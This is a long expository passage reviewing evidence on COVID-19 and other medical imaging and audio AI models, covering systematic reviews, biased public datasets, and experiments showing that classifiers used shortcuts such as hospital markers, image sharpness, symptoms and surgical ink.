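Born, Beymer and colleagues (2021), in *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19*, reached a milder verdict than Roberts and colleagues on much the same literature. They collected 463 papers from all of 2020 and assessed the 437 that were not reviews, scoring each from 0 to 1 in five categories. They used the total to rate each paper's maturity as low, medium or high. Almost 70% were rated low, and 12 papers were rated high.

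Born and colleagues mention the contrast with the finding that no model was usable, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. An additive score lets a strength in one category make up for a weakness in another, which PROBAST does not allow. Born and colleagues also claim only that the 12 papers met much higher standards than the rest, and their table of limitations includes some familiar problems. In one of the 12, a CT model with an AUC of 0.95, the COVID-19 patients were from China and the patients with other kinds of pneumonia were from the United States. Another model came from a single centre, and its AUC fell from 0.95 on internal data to 0.88 on external data.

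Some of these tools reached patients. Developers built one CT system in four weeks and put it into 16 hospitals. They reported that it was far more sensitive than radiologists, although it failed on scans with metal or motion artefacts. One hospital routinely used another group's program to measure the affected lung area. Getting these systems into use was an achievement, but it doesn't establish that patients benefited.

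Born and colleagues also found that the machine learning work matched clinical practice poorly. CT accounted for 84% of the clinical papers on lung imaging and X-rays for 10%, but half of the machine learning papers used X-rays. Of the machine learning papers, 72% aimed at diagnosis, even though the American College of Radiology regarded imaging as inconclusive for detecting COVID-19. The likely reason for the mismatch is that X-ray collections were easy to download. Almost 70% of the papers used public databases, which typically held images from a few hundred patients at most, taken on a mixture of machines, with little information about the patients. X-ray papers had an average maturity score of 1.3 out of 5, compared with 2.1 for CT papers.

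Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues reviewed the X-ray datasets rather than the models. According to a summary by Vega, Schneider and Satagopam, only 9 of more than a hundred datasets were documented well enough to assess their risk of bias. The nine did not include the most popular datasets, which had been used in over two hundred peer-reviewed articles. *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* (Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues, 2023) later examined 19 such datasets and likewise described careless mixing of sources and poor control over patient information and image capture.

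So many models had the same faults partly because hundreds of teams used the same few biased datasets. The number of flawed papers that reviewers count therefore partly reflects repeated use of those datasets.

### Excellent scores in studies nobody should rely on

*Machine Learning Models for Image-Based Diagnosis and Prognosis of COVID-19* (Montazeri, ZahediNasab and colleagues, 2021) covered 44 imaging studies published up to 24 May 2020. It concluded that the models showed "excellent discriminative performance" but that none should be used in practice.

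Both statements can be true because the performance figures came from the developers' own tests. Eighteen studies used cross-validation, 19 used a random split, and only five tested a model on an independent dataset. If the cases and controls came from different places, a network could score almost perfectly on the internal tests by recognising the places.

Montazeri and colleagues also found that deep networks generally did better than other methods. This is hard to interpret because the studies used different images, which may have contained shortcuts. If they did, a method that was better at recognising the source of an image would also have scored higher.

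The review's text rates all 44 studies at high risk of bias, but its table marks three as unclear. Under PROBAST's rule, one of those three should be high because it has two high-risk domains, and one study marked high should be unclear because it has none. Applying the rule throughout the table still gives 41 high and three unclear. The researchers also counted the difficulty of interpreting deep networks as a weakness in the analysis domain, although a model that nobody can interpret may still have an unbiased test score. These problems do not change the general picture, but they show that risk-of-bias ratings are judgements and that reviewers make mistakes.

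| Review | What it assessed | Standard | Number that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues | 62 chest imaging studies, after a quality screen | Potential clinical use | 0 |
| Wynants and colleagues, final version | 606 prognostic models or validations | Low risk of bias | 29 |
| Born and colleagues | 437 imaging papers | High total score for maturity | 12 |
| Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues | More than 100 X-ray datasets | Enough documentation to assess bias | 9 |
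| Montazeri and colleagues | 44 imaging studies | Recommended for use | 0 |

The figures in the last column measure different things, and the reviews cover many of the same papers, so adding the figures up would make no sense.

### Do strict criteria discard usable models?

PROBAST rates a study by its worst domain, so some models that work will be rated at high risk of bias. Critics could also argue that its rules suit regression better than deep learning. Montazeri and colleagues found it hard to apply in full to models that take images as input. The reviewers also weren't neutral about standards. Collins, Riley and Van Calster, who wrote much of the guidance on sample size and calibration described earlier, co-wrote the living review, and the problem it reported most often was inadequate sample size.

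*Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* took existing models that predicted death among hospital patients and tested them on new patients. Every candidate in the living review at that point had a high risk of bias in at least one domain, so excluding models by their overall rating would have left none to test. The study instead excluded models with a high risk in the participants domain, models that didn't fit its question and all imaging algorithms. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, a later study in low- and middle-income countries, similarly excluded models with a high risk for participants or predictors but not those with a high risk for analysis alone.

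This seems a sensible compromise. Retesting a model can replace a flawed evaluation with a sound one, but it can't change which patients the model was trained on.

For imaging models, though, the compromise would not have changed many ratings. In Montazeri and colleagues' table, only eight of the 41 high-risk studies are rated that way because of the analysis domain alone. The other 33 have a high risk for participants, predictors or outcome, so they would still be rated high-risk if a reader ignored the whole analysis domain, including sample size and calibration.

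The objection is stronger for prognostic scores, where the result depends on what reviewers value most. *A Systematic Review of Predictor Composition, Outcomes, Risk of Bias, and Validation* examined 49 scores in depth and found five at low risk of bias. It recommends only one for clinical use, the 4C Mortality Score, because of the number and variety of studies that had tested it. That score is not one of the five that Wynants and colleagues singled out, so a doctor choosing a tool would have got different advice from the two reviews.

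A hospital considering immediate use of a model should want a low risk of bias in every domain, and in 2020 it was reasonable to conclude that no chest imaging model met that standard. A researcher choosing which models to test properly can accept a higher risk, because including a bad one does little harm.

### Why a count of flaws is not a diagnosis

The reviews are good evidence of how common each flaw was, but much weaker evidence of how any flaw affected a particular model. In Montazeri and colleagues' table, 29 of the 44 studies have a high risk in at least two domains, and eight have a high risk in all four. If one of those models had failed at a new hospital, nobody could have determined from the rating whether the controls, the labels or the sample size caused the failure.

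Most of the imaging models had not been tested on independent patients, so it was not known whether they would fail on them. When a paper reports that the controls were children, a reviewer can tell that the network could have used age. Finding out whether it did takes an experiment, such as hiding the lungs in the images and checking whether the model still scores well.

### The same mistakes with monkeypox

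When monkeypox spread in 2022, researchers repeated the pattern within weeks. Vega, Schneider and Satagopam traced it to a preprint and an image collection whose creators cited a public repository of COVID-19 X-rays as their inspiration. The collection had 43 images labelled monkeypox, 47 chickenpox, 17 measles and 54 normal skin. The images were found through Google, some were from commercial photo libraries, and no medical expert had verified the labels. The preprint reported 97% accuracy at telling monkeypox from chickenpox and 88% at telling it from everything else.

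Vega and colleagues covered the visible blisters and rashes with rectangles and trained the same kind of network on the rest of each photograph. It was right 94% of the time in the first task and 91% in the second. With the lesions hidden, the network must have relied mostly on other features, perhaps the background, the body part or the style of the photograph.

The experiment is limited because the rectangles may have given the network clues to the right answer, since their number and position depend on how the rash is spread. The dataset is also tiny and unbalanced. If the second task used all the images in their original proportions, a program that never answered "monkeypox" would be right 73% of the time. Even so, accuracy fell only slightly in the first task and not at all in the second, so the original scores were no evidence that the network had learned to recognise the disease.

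The creators of the collection told Vega and colleagues that they had done the work as part of their graduate training. By November 2022, at least six peer-reviewed publications had cited the collection, and some researchers had built classifiers on its images. Born and colleagues had found a similar pattern with COVID-19, where a paper's monthly citation rate correlated more strongly with how early it appeared (0.35) than with its maturity score (0.12). Researchers use the first dataset available during an outbreak because it is first, and other papers already depend on it by the time someone checks it.

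Two more recent sources show that these problems persist, but not whether they have become rarer, because neither compares similar studies over time. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* still warns about poorly documented "remix" datasets and adds that the problem is not unique to COVID-19. In the 2026 review of sepsis models described earlier, most studies lacked a strict test on separate data.

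Some developers have avoided public collections altogether. The same overview describes a team that assembled 341,355 chest X-ray examinations from 15 American hospitals and clinics. Its model matched expert readers on another 20,000 examinations that were not used to develop it. An archive of that size makes it much less likely that one hospital's practices will dominate the data. But contracts and privacy rules keep such data private, so outside researchers struggle to verify the results.

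## Experiments that exposed shortcuts in COVID-19 models

Within weeks of the first COVID-19 detectors, researchers began to test whether a network could still get the right answers when the lungs were hidden. Most detectors took their positive cases from one public collection on GitHub. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) suspected that a network trained this way might learn to recognise images from that collection instead of signs of the disease.

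### X-rays with the lungs blacked out

Maguolo and Nanni took the 144 frontal X-rays then in the GitHub collection and added images from the NIH archive, from CheXpert and from a Kaggle set of 5,863 children's X-rays. They resized each image so that its shorter side measured 360 pixels, then covered the middle with a 300-by-300-pixel black square, which hid up to 69% of the image, including most of the lungs. They then trained AlexNet, a fairly simple convolutional network, to identify which collection each image came from.

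With the lungs hidden, the AUC for telling the COVID-19 collection from another source was 0.93 for the NIH images and 0.99 for both CheXpert and the children's X-rays. The rebuilt CheXNet had an AUC of only 0.750 for pneumonia with the lungs in full view. When Maguolo and Nanni also evened out the contrast and cropped the images to similar proportions, the three AUCs for telling the sources apart were still between 0.92 and 0.97.

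In a second experiment, again with the lungs hidden, they trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from all others. The negative images in the test came from an archive not used in training. With so little of the lungs visible, a fair test should have given an AUC of about 0.5. The AUC was 0.68 when the archive was the NIH's, 0.62 when it was CheXpert and 0.36 when it was the children's X-rays.

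The network labelled nearly every image in this experiment as COVID-19. Maguolo and Nanni think the GitHub collection had no consistent style for the network to learn, because doctors all over the world had uploaded its images. The network instead learned what its negative archives looked like and labelled anything that looked different as COVID-19. The children's X-rays resembled those archives even less than the COVID-19 images did, which explains an AUC below 0.5. Such a detector would diagnose COVID-19 in almost everybody at a new hospital.

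Blacking out the lungs shows how much a network could learn from the rest of the image, but a network that sees the whole image might still rely on the lungs. The black square also hid traces of the source in the middle of the image, so Maguolo and Nanni regard their figures as a minimum for how well a network can recognise a source. They recommend that any study using the collection report how well a network does at this task alone.

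### Two datasets and a large loss of performance

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated what networks learn from complete images. They built two datasets from public archives and used DenseNet-121, a network design common in published COVID-19 detectors.

| | COVID-19 images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408 images of 262 patients, from the GitHub collection, which took them from scientific publications and websites | 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, from one US hospital (the NIH archive) |
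| Dataset II | 1,596 images of 1,015 patients, from several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | 96,270 images of 63,939 patients, from one hospital in Valencia (PadChest) |

Like the data used for many published detectors, Dataset I takes all its positive images from one source and all its negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues call this near worst-case confounding. They expected fewer shortcuts in Dataset II because its images came from a single region and the same research team had published both archives.

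Networks trained on Dataset I did well on held-out patients from Dataset I but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. If performance means the margin above an AUC of 0.5, a drop from 0.98 to 0.74, for example, would be a loss of half. Networks trained on Dataset II also did well on their own dataset and badly on the other. Maguolo and Nanni had suggested finding negative images that resembled the positive ones, but taking both from the same region was evidently not enough. The negative images in Dataset II were older and came from only one hospital.

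Randomness in training is unlikely to explain these losses. The team eventually audited hundreds of slightly different models to allow for it, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

### Ruling out other explanations

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop in performance on external data, because the drop alone does not prove that a network used a shortcut. One possibility was that a large network can learn irrelevant details that a simpler model would miss, so they repeated the experiment with AlexNet and with a logistic regression on 1,024 image features extracted by a network trained on everyday photographs. Neither generalized better. The main network had also learned to predict 14 other findings alongside COVID-19, but training it without them made no difference.

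Another possibility was that "COVID-19" meant different things in the two datasets. Doctors tend to publish X-rays that show a disease clearly, whereas patients in Valencia were counted as positive on the basis of a laboratory test, so some may have had normal-looking lungs. Even a network that had learned the genuine signs of COVID-19 would miss those patients. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Valencia images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the gap remained.

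The team concluded that shortcuts were the best remaining explanation. But a network might also fail on images from a new source because it learned genuine signs of disease only as they appear in images from the original source. To distinguish this from a shortcut, they had to examine which parts of the image the networks used.

### Saliency maps and generated images

A saliency map gives each pixel a score for its contribution to a prediction. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called Expected Gradients, which calculates the score of pixel *i* in an X-ray *x* as the average of

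(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

Here *f* is the network's output, *x′* is a reference X-ray drawn at random from the negative training images, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The computer blends the X-ray being explained with the reference in the proportion α and measures how much a small change in the pixel changes the output. It multiplies this by the difference between the two X-rays at that pixel, then averages the result over many references and blends. For a model that adds up the pixels with fixed weights, a pixel's score is its weight times its difference from the average negative training image.

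The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters staff place on an X-ray to show left and right. These markers looked different in the positive and negative sources. Other highlighted features included arrows on the published images, the edges of the picture, the outline of the heart and the diaphragm. In one COVID-19 image, only the diaphragm was highlighted. Radiologists don't usually look there for COVID-19, and DeGrave and colleagues attribute its importance to differences in how patients stood or sat and in the direction of the X-ray beam.

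A saliency map shows where the important pixels are, but a person still has to guess which features there affected the network's output. The team therefore trained a CycleGAN, in which one network converts negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and another does the reverse. A separate network is trained to distinguish the converted images from real ones, and the converters improve until it can no longer do so reliably. Training also penalizes the converters if an image converted and then converted back differs from the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

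The CycleGAN made the lungs whiter to make an X-ray look positive, and COVID-19 can have the same effect. It also often added or removed markers and annotations, and it changed the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably gave the converted images the opposite diagnosis, so the changes must have included most of the features that the classifiers used. But the CycleGAN changed the lungs and the markers together, so this test could not separate their effects.

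### Swapping the markers

To isolate the effect of the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped those on a positive and a negative X-ray, leaving the rest of both images unchanged. In the example they report, the predicted log odds of COVID-19 (the natural logarithm of the odds) rose by 13.85 for the negative image and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. The swap therefore multiplied the odds for the negative image by about a million and divided those for the positive image by about 280.

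Almost any edit to an image will change a network's output a little, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size for comparison. They calculated the p-value as

p = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

where *n* is the number of random patches and *r* is the number that had a larger effect than the marker. For the positive image, no random patch had a larger effect (p = 0.001). For the negative image, four did (p = 0.005). The team also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the upper corners, where they tended to appear in COVID-19 images. The odds rose about 700-fold, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

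These experiments are the most direct evidence that the networks used shortcuts, because nothing about the patient's lungs changed. They do not measure how much of the networks' accuracy came from the markers. Suppose a network uses three features typical of the COVID-19 images: a style of marker, bright borders and whiter lungs. It adds 4 to the log odds for each feature present and subtracts 4 for each one absent. An image with all three has log odds of 12. Swapping its marker reduces this to 4 and divides the odds by nearly 3,000, but the predicted risk is still 98%. If every image in the test set had either all three features or none, the marker would strongly affect the output but contribute nothing to accuracy, because the other two features would give the same diagnoses.

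A millionfold increase in the odds may not change the diagnosis either. If the network had originally put the risk at one in ten million, the increase would raise it to only about 9%. Measuring how much the markers contribute to accuracy would require replacing them throughout the test set and recalculating the AUC. Even this would underestimate their contribution if the network could use another shortcut instead.

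### Shortcuts that survive an external test

Some shortcuts, like the tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs, work at both the development hospital and a new one, so an external test doesn't reveal them. DeGrave and colleagues warn that this can happen with COVID-19 models too. They found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either feature is associated with COVID-19 at both, a classifier can rely on that feature without losing accuracy at the new hospital.

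Staff often take X-rays from front to back when a patient is too ill to stand and from back to front otherwise. Suppose that at two hospitals, 80% of COVID-19 patients and 30% of other patients have front-to-back images. A network that recognised only the direction of the beam would have an AUC of 0.75 at both. If it were developed at one hospital and tested at the other, its AUC wouldn't drop, although it had learned nothing about the lungs and the staff already knew which patients couldn't stand. At a clinic that took every X-ray in the same direction, its AUC would be 0.5.

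The COVID-19 classifiers used the patient's position in the image as one such shortcut. Position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues reason that half of the networks' performance came from shortcuts that failed on the other dataset, and that some of the remaining half came from shortcuts that worked on both. They conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease.

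This conclusion is plausible, but they did not measure the share directly. The half that disappeared may have included genuine signs that the networks could recognise only in images from a familiar source. A network can also be trained to recognise sex, but the COVID-19 classifiers did not necessarily use it.

### Detecting differences in sharpness and contrast

Saliency maps are not much help in finding shortcuts based on differences in sharpness and contrast between imaging machines, because these differences affect the entire image, including the lungs. If a map highlights the lungs, the network may be detecting pneumonia there or responding to how sharp the ribs look.

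Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, trained networks they call "shortcut detectives" to detect only differences in sharpness or contrast. They took 46,894 X-rays with no abnormal findings from MIMIC-CXR, randomly split them in half and altered the sharpness of one half. They then trained a network to tell the halves apart, and did the same for contrast. Since the X-rays were all normal and the split was random, only the alteration could distinguish the two halves.

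Each detective had to pass two tests before the researchers would rely on it. The first used X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital system, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals and the same months. A detective should not be able to separate these groups, and the AUCs across five network designs were near chance, ranging from 0.47 to 0.56. This test was needed because pneumonia also changes the contrast of the lungs, so a detective that responded to the disease would falsely indicate shortcuts. In the second test, the researchers altered the sharpness or contrast of one group, and every detective separated the groups perfectly.

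Zhang and colleagues measured how well sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative images. In COVIDx, a public dataset from an open-source project, the AUC was 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. In three datasets curated by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, and the researchers judged these datasets free of both shortcuts. Some of these AUCs differ from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, but such small differences give a network very little to exploit.

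One of the three datasets came from the Valencia region, as did the positive images in DeGrave and colleagues' Dataset II. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different negative images. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from the same 11 hospitals and months as the positive images, while DeGrave and colleagues used older images from a single hospital. The same source of COVID-19 images can therefore be safe or misleading, depending on which negative images researchers combine with it.

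Zhang and colleagues also trained a diagnostic network on COVIDx. Its AUC was 1.00 on the internal test set and 0.57 to 0.61 on the three curated datasets. A network trained on the Henry Ford images had a lower internal AUC of 0.78, but its AUC was almost as high on other datasets. The comparison doesn't show that sharpness and contrast caused the COVIDx network's failure, because the two training sets also came from different patients and could have differed in their markers and labels. A detective detects only the kind of shortcut it was trained on, so a dataset in which it finds none could still contain others. But researchers can use the method before training a diagnostic model, and it can detect shortcuts that remain after they crop images to the lungs.

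### Coughs, speech and symptoms

The public X-ray collections seldom included enough patient information for researchers to make the infected and uninfected groups comparable. A British study of voice recordings collected enough, which makes it the cleanest test of shortcuts in COVID-19 models.

Researchers had hoped that a phone could detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana (2020), in *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*, built a model using recordings that 5,320 people had submitted through a website. It reportedly detected every infected person who had no symptoms, with a specificity of 83.2%. Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, point out that most participants had reported their own infection status and that the test data may not have been properly separate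 from the training data. By July 2022, 93 papers had reported evidence that such models could work, and 44 of them gave an AUC or F1 score above 0.90.

The UK government commissioned a larger dataset to check these claims. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings from 67,842 adults, 23,514 of whom had tested positive by PCR. Each person read out a sentence, breathed out sharply three times and coughed. The researchers set their analysis plan in advance.

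Participants came from the Test and Trace service, which mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been in contact with a case, and from REACT-1, a survey that tested a random sample of the population. Pigoli and colleagues report that, in the data up to November 2021, Test and Trace supplied 13,035 infected and 962 uninfected participants, while REACT-1 supplied 164 infected and 22,857 uninfected. Guessing infection status from the source alone would therefore have been correct 97% of the time. Symptoms also correlated much more strongly with infection among participants (0.66) than in an illustrative random sample of the general population (0.15).

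When Coppock and colleagues divided the participants at random into training and test sets, as earlier studies had done, their best network had an AUC of 0.846 on the spoken sentence. They then made a matched test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, with equal numbers of each for every combination of recruitment source, sex, ten-year age band and six items about symptoms and asthma. None of these factors could help a network distinguish the two groups, and the AUC was 0.619.

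Part of this drop came from a change in the training data, because the network in the matched test had trained on a different set of participants. That network had an AUC of 0.800 on a demanding unmatched test set that included regions and first languages excluded from training. Its fall from 0.800 to 0.619 is the fairest measure of the effect of matching, because only the test participants changed. For coughs, which had started this line of research, the matched AUC was between 0.54 and 0.58, depending on the model and on whether the person coughed once or three times.

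Coppock and colleagues also calculated how well a single yes-or-no question about symptoms would perform in three settings. The table compares the question with the network that analysed recordings of the sentence. The general population is simulated, with symptoms in 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people.

| Test participants | AUC of the question "Any symptoms?" | AUC of the audio network |
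|---|---|---|
| As recruited | 0.85 | 0.846 |
| Simulated general population | 0.73 | 0.733 |
| Matched | 0.50 | 0.619 |

The AUCs in the first two rows are close, as one would expect if the network mostly detected whether people had symptoms, although two methods can have the same AUC for different reasons. The matched test is stronger evidence because it removed the information about symptoms, and the network then lost most of its advantage over chance.

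Symptoms are a different kind of shortcut from a letter on an X-ray, because a network that detects a cough or sore throat has detected a real effect of COVID-19. But the way participants joined the study exaggerated how well symptoms predict infection, and a questionnaire can collect the same information more easily. In the simulated general population, a model that used reported symptoms, age, sex and a few other facts had an AUC of 0.757, slightly better than the audio network's 0.733. A model that used both had an AUC of 0.787, so the recordings added a little information, despite the paper's title. On another team's data, the symptom model had an AUC of 0.81, against 0.68 for the audio network and 0.66 for that team's own network.

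Whether such a small gain is worth having depends on the costs of a wrong answer. Coppock and colleagues measure the benefit of a test in infections prevented. If a false negative does no additional harm, the expected benefit per person tested is

π · sensitivity · (R − ε) − (1 − π) · (1 − specificity) · ε

where π is the share of people infected, *R* is the number of others each would infect, and ε is the harm of isolating one person, expressed as a number of infections. Suppose 2% of people are infected and *R* is 1. The question about symptoms has a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 80%. If ε is 0.02, asking 1,000 people has a net benefit equal to about 9 prevented infections. If ε is 0.2, it does more harm than good, equal to about 29 extra infections. Across the values that the researchers tried, adding the recordings to the symptom model sometimes increased the benefit and sometimes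 reduced it.

The matched AUC of 0.619 may reflect a sound of COVID-19 that people can't notice themselves, or something the researchers had not measured, such as background noise or unreported symptoms. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person. If infection were the only reason the two groups sounded different, the AUC should have dropped to about 0.5. For their simplest model it dropped from 0.60 to 0.55, which suggests that other differences remained. The researchers do not consider this conclusive, and a real effect of the virus could have influenced which recordings were most similar. If unmeasured differences contributed, 0.619 overstates how well the network could detect COVID-19 beyond the symptoms people can report themselves.

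## Experiments that exposed shortcuts in other medical models

Experiments on pneumonia, skin cancer, tumour slides and medical exam questions found problems similar to the shortcuts in the COVID-19 detectors. Researchers had not rushed these other models, so the haste and makeshift data of the pandemic cannot be the only cause of such problems. The experiments follow four designs, which support different conclusions.

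| Design | What the researcher does | What a clear result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the mix of hospitals | Trains the same network on data in which the hospital predicts the disease strongly, weakly or not at all | The link between hospital and disease changed what the network learned | Which parts of the image gave the hospital away |
| Adding or removing a marker | Tests a finished model on the same cases with and without the marker | The marker changes this model's output | How often the marker appears in practice |
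| Comparing within subgroups | Scores the model separately on, say, patients with and without a chest tube | The overall score hides a group for whom the model does worse | Whether a shortcut or harder cases caused the drop |
| Asking for the impossible | Withholds the information a model should need, or asks for something the image doesn't show | The data offer another way to the answer | Whether a model with full information would also use it |

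### Pneumonia at two hospitals

Zech and colleagues, whose rebuilt CheXNet lost accuracy at Mount Sinai, also trained the network on Mount Sinai images and on images from both hospitals combined. They tested each version on held-out patients from the two hospitals and on the Indiana images. The table gives the AUCs for pneumonia.

| Training images | NIH test set | Mount Sinai test set | Both test sets pooled | Indiana |
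|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The version trained on both hospitals scored much higher than the others on the pooled test set. Within each hospital, however, it did about as well as the version trained there alone. Its advantage came from comparisons between images from different hospitals. The pooled AUC is based on pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, and in nearly three quarters of these pairs, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

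The internal score of 0.931 greatly overstated what the network could do at any one hospital, because recognising whether an image came from the NIH or Mount Sinai helped it on the pooled data. That is no help within a single hospital network in Indiana, where it scored 0.815. "Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs" treats this drop as a failure to generalize. The fairer comparison is with the network's scores within each training site, 0.805 and 0.733, and by that standard performance did not fall, though the 95% interval for Indiana is wide (0.745 to 0.885).

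The two hospitals differed in many ways besides their pneumonia rates, so Zech and colleagues ran an experiment in which they set the rates themselves. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The third column below gives the AUC of ranking patients by hospital alone, calculated from the two hospitals' rates.

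| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network's AUC, both hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did equally well internally and in Indiana. When the rates differed, the internal AUC rose by up to 0.16, because the network had learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia. The AUC rose whichever hospital had more pneumonia, which rules out the explanation that Mount Sinai's patients looked sicker. The researchers controlled the association between hospital and pneumonia instead of finding it in the data, so this experiment supports a causal claim more directly than most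 in this literature.

The evidence that this worsened predictions for patients elsewhere is weaker. The Indiana AUC was 0.732 for the network trained on the balanced group and 0.641 for the one trained on the group with the most pneumonia at Mount Sinai, but the 95% intervals overlap (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730). The paper's significance tests compare each network's internal score with its own Indiana score, and a rise in the internal score is enough to make that difference significant. In the two most unbalanced groups, one hospital contributed only about 10 pneumonia cases, so the network had few examples of the disease on that hospital's films.

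A network trained to recognise the hospital where an X-ray was taken did so correctly for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were particularly informative, but other parts of the image also identified the hospital. Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions each and found that, on average, about 36 of the regions identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty. This somewhat exaggerates how widely the clues were spread, because a deep network's features for one region also draw on the surrounding area. Even so, covering the tokens would probably not have prevented the network from identifying the hospital.

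Data from a single hospital can also contain shortcuts. Another network sorted 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai by whether they came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, and made no errors. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

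Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could have used the department as a shortcut, but it would have gained almost nothing. Over nine tenths of these X-rays came from the wards, and ranking them by department alone would give an AUC of about 0.51. A scanner used only in intensive care would be a much more useful shortcut.

### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

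A network trained on two hospitals could hardly learn to ignore differences between hospitals in general. Foundation models for pathology are trained on far more varied data. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them, including one trained on 1.5 million slides. Each model turns an image of a small square of tissue into a list of 384 to 2,048 numbers, which other researchers can use to train a simple classifier to make a diagnosis.

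Kömen and colleagues first trained classifiers on the foundation models' outputs to identify which source a square of tissue came from, keeping the training and test patients separate. With lung tumours from five sources, the simplest kind of linear classifier was right more than 90% of the time for most of the models, compared with about 20% for guessing. With lymph nodes from two Dutch hospitals, it was almost always right. The newer models, which generally do better on medical tasks, tended to carry more information about the source.

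To test whether a diagnosis would depend on this information, the researchers trained classifiers to separate cancerous from healthy lymph-node tissue under different degrees of confounding. Each training set had 30,000 squares, half of them cancerous and half from each hospital. In the balanced set, each hospital supplied half the cancerous squares. In the others, one hospital supplied 67%, 83% or all of the cancerous squares, and the other supplied the same share of the healthy ones. The test set completely reversed the link between hospital and diagnosis, with all the cancerous tissue coming from the hospital that had supplied less of it in training.

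Accuracy was above 90% after balanced training. It was markedly lower at 83%, and at 100% it was below the 50% expected from guessing.

The experiment's extreme design makes the 100% error rate less serious than it sounds. When one hospital supplies all the cancer and the other all the healthy tissue, a model can fit the training data equally well by learning to recognise cancer or by learning to recognise the hospital. The test set reversed the pairing, so a classifier that relied entirely on the hospital would get every case wrong. No real clinic would reverse the association this way.

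The 83% version is more informative because a classifier could be right over 90% of the time from the tissue but only 83% of the time from the hospital, and it still relied on the hospital enough to lose accuracy. An ideal learner would have lost some accuracy too, since it would use the hospital to decide wherever the tissue was ambiguous. Kömen and colleagues suspect an additional cause, which Hermann and colleagues demonstrated with circles and squares, that networks tend to rely on features that are easy to extract. Kömen's team also found that the hospital accounted for much of the largest variation in the models' output. By that measure, a square of cancerous tissue from one hospital could be as far from cancerous tissue at the other hospital as from healthy tissue at its own. A program that looks up similar past cases would therefore have trouble finding patients with the same disease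 at another hospital.

Two of the newer models, UNI and Virchow, held up slightly better than older ones at 67% and 83%, even though newer models generally encoded the hospital more strongly. How easily a researcher can identify the hospital from a model's output is therefore a poor measure of how much a diagnosis will depend on the hospital. The experiment used 14 slides from each hospital, so the ranking of the nine models may not be reliable. Standardising the colours of the slides helped but did not restore the accuracy achieved with balanced training.

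### Ink around moles

A researcher without access to a model's training data can still alter the images it receives. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues did this with a melanoma-recognition network approved in Europe as a medical device. They used three sets of images of 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas: without ink, with the gentian violet that surgeons use to mark skin, and cropped to remove the ink.

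| Images | Melanomas found (of 23) | False alarms (among 107 benign moles) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the number of false alarms, cutting specificity from 84% to 46%, but lowered the AUC by less than 0.05. It raised the scores of both benign moles and melanomas, so many benign moles crossed the threshold while the ranking of patients changed much less. Comparing only the AUCs would have made the effect of the ink look small.

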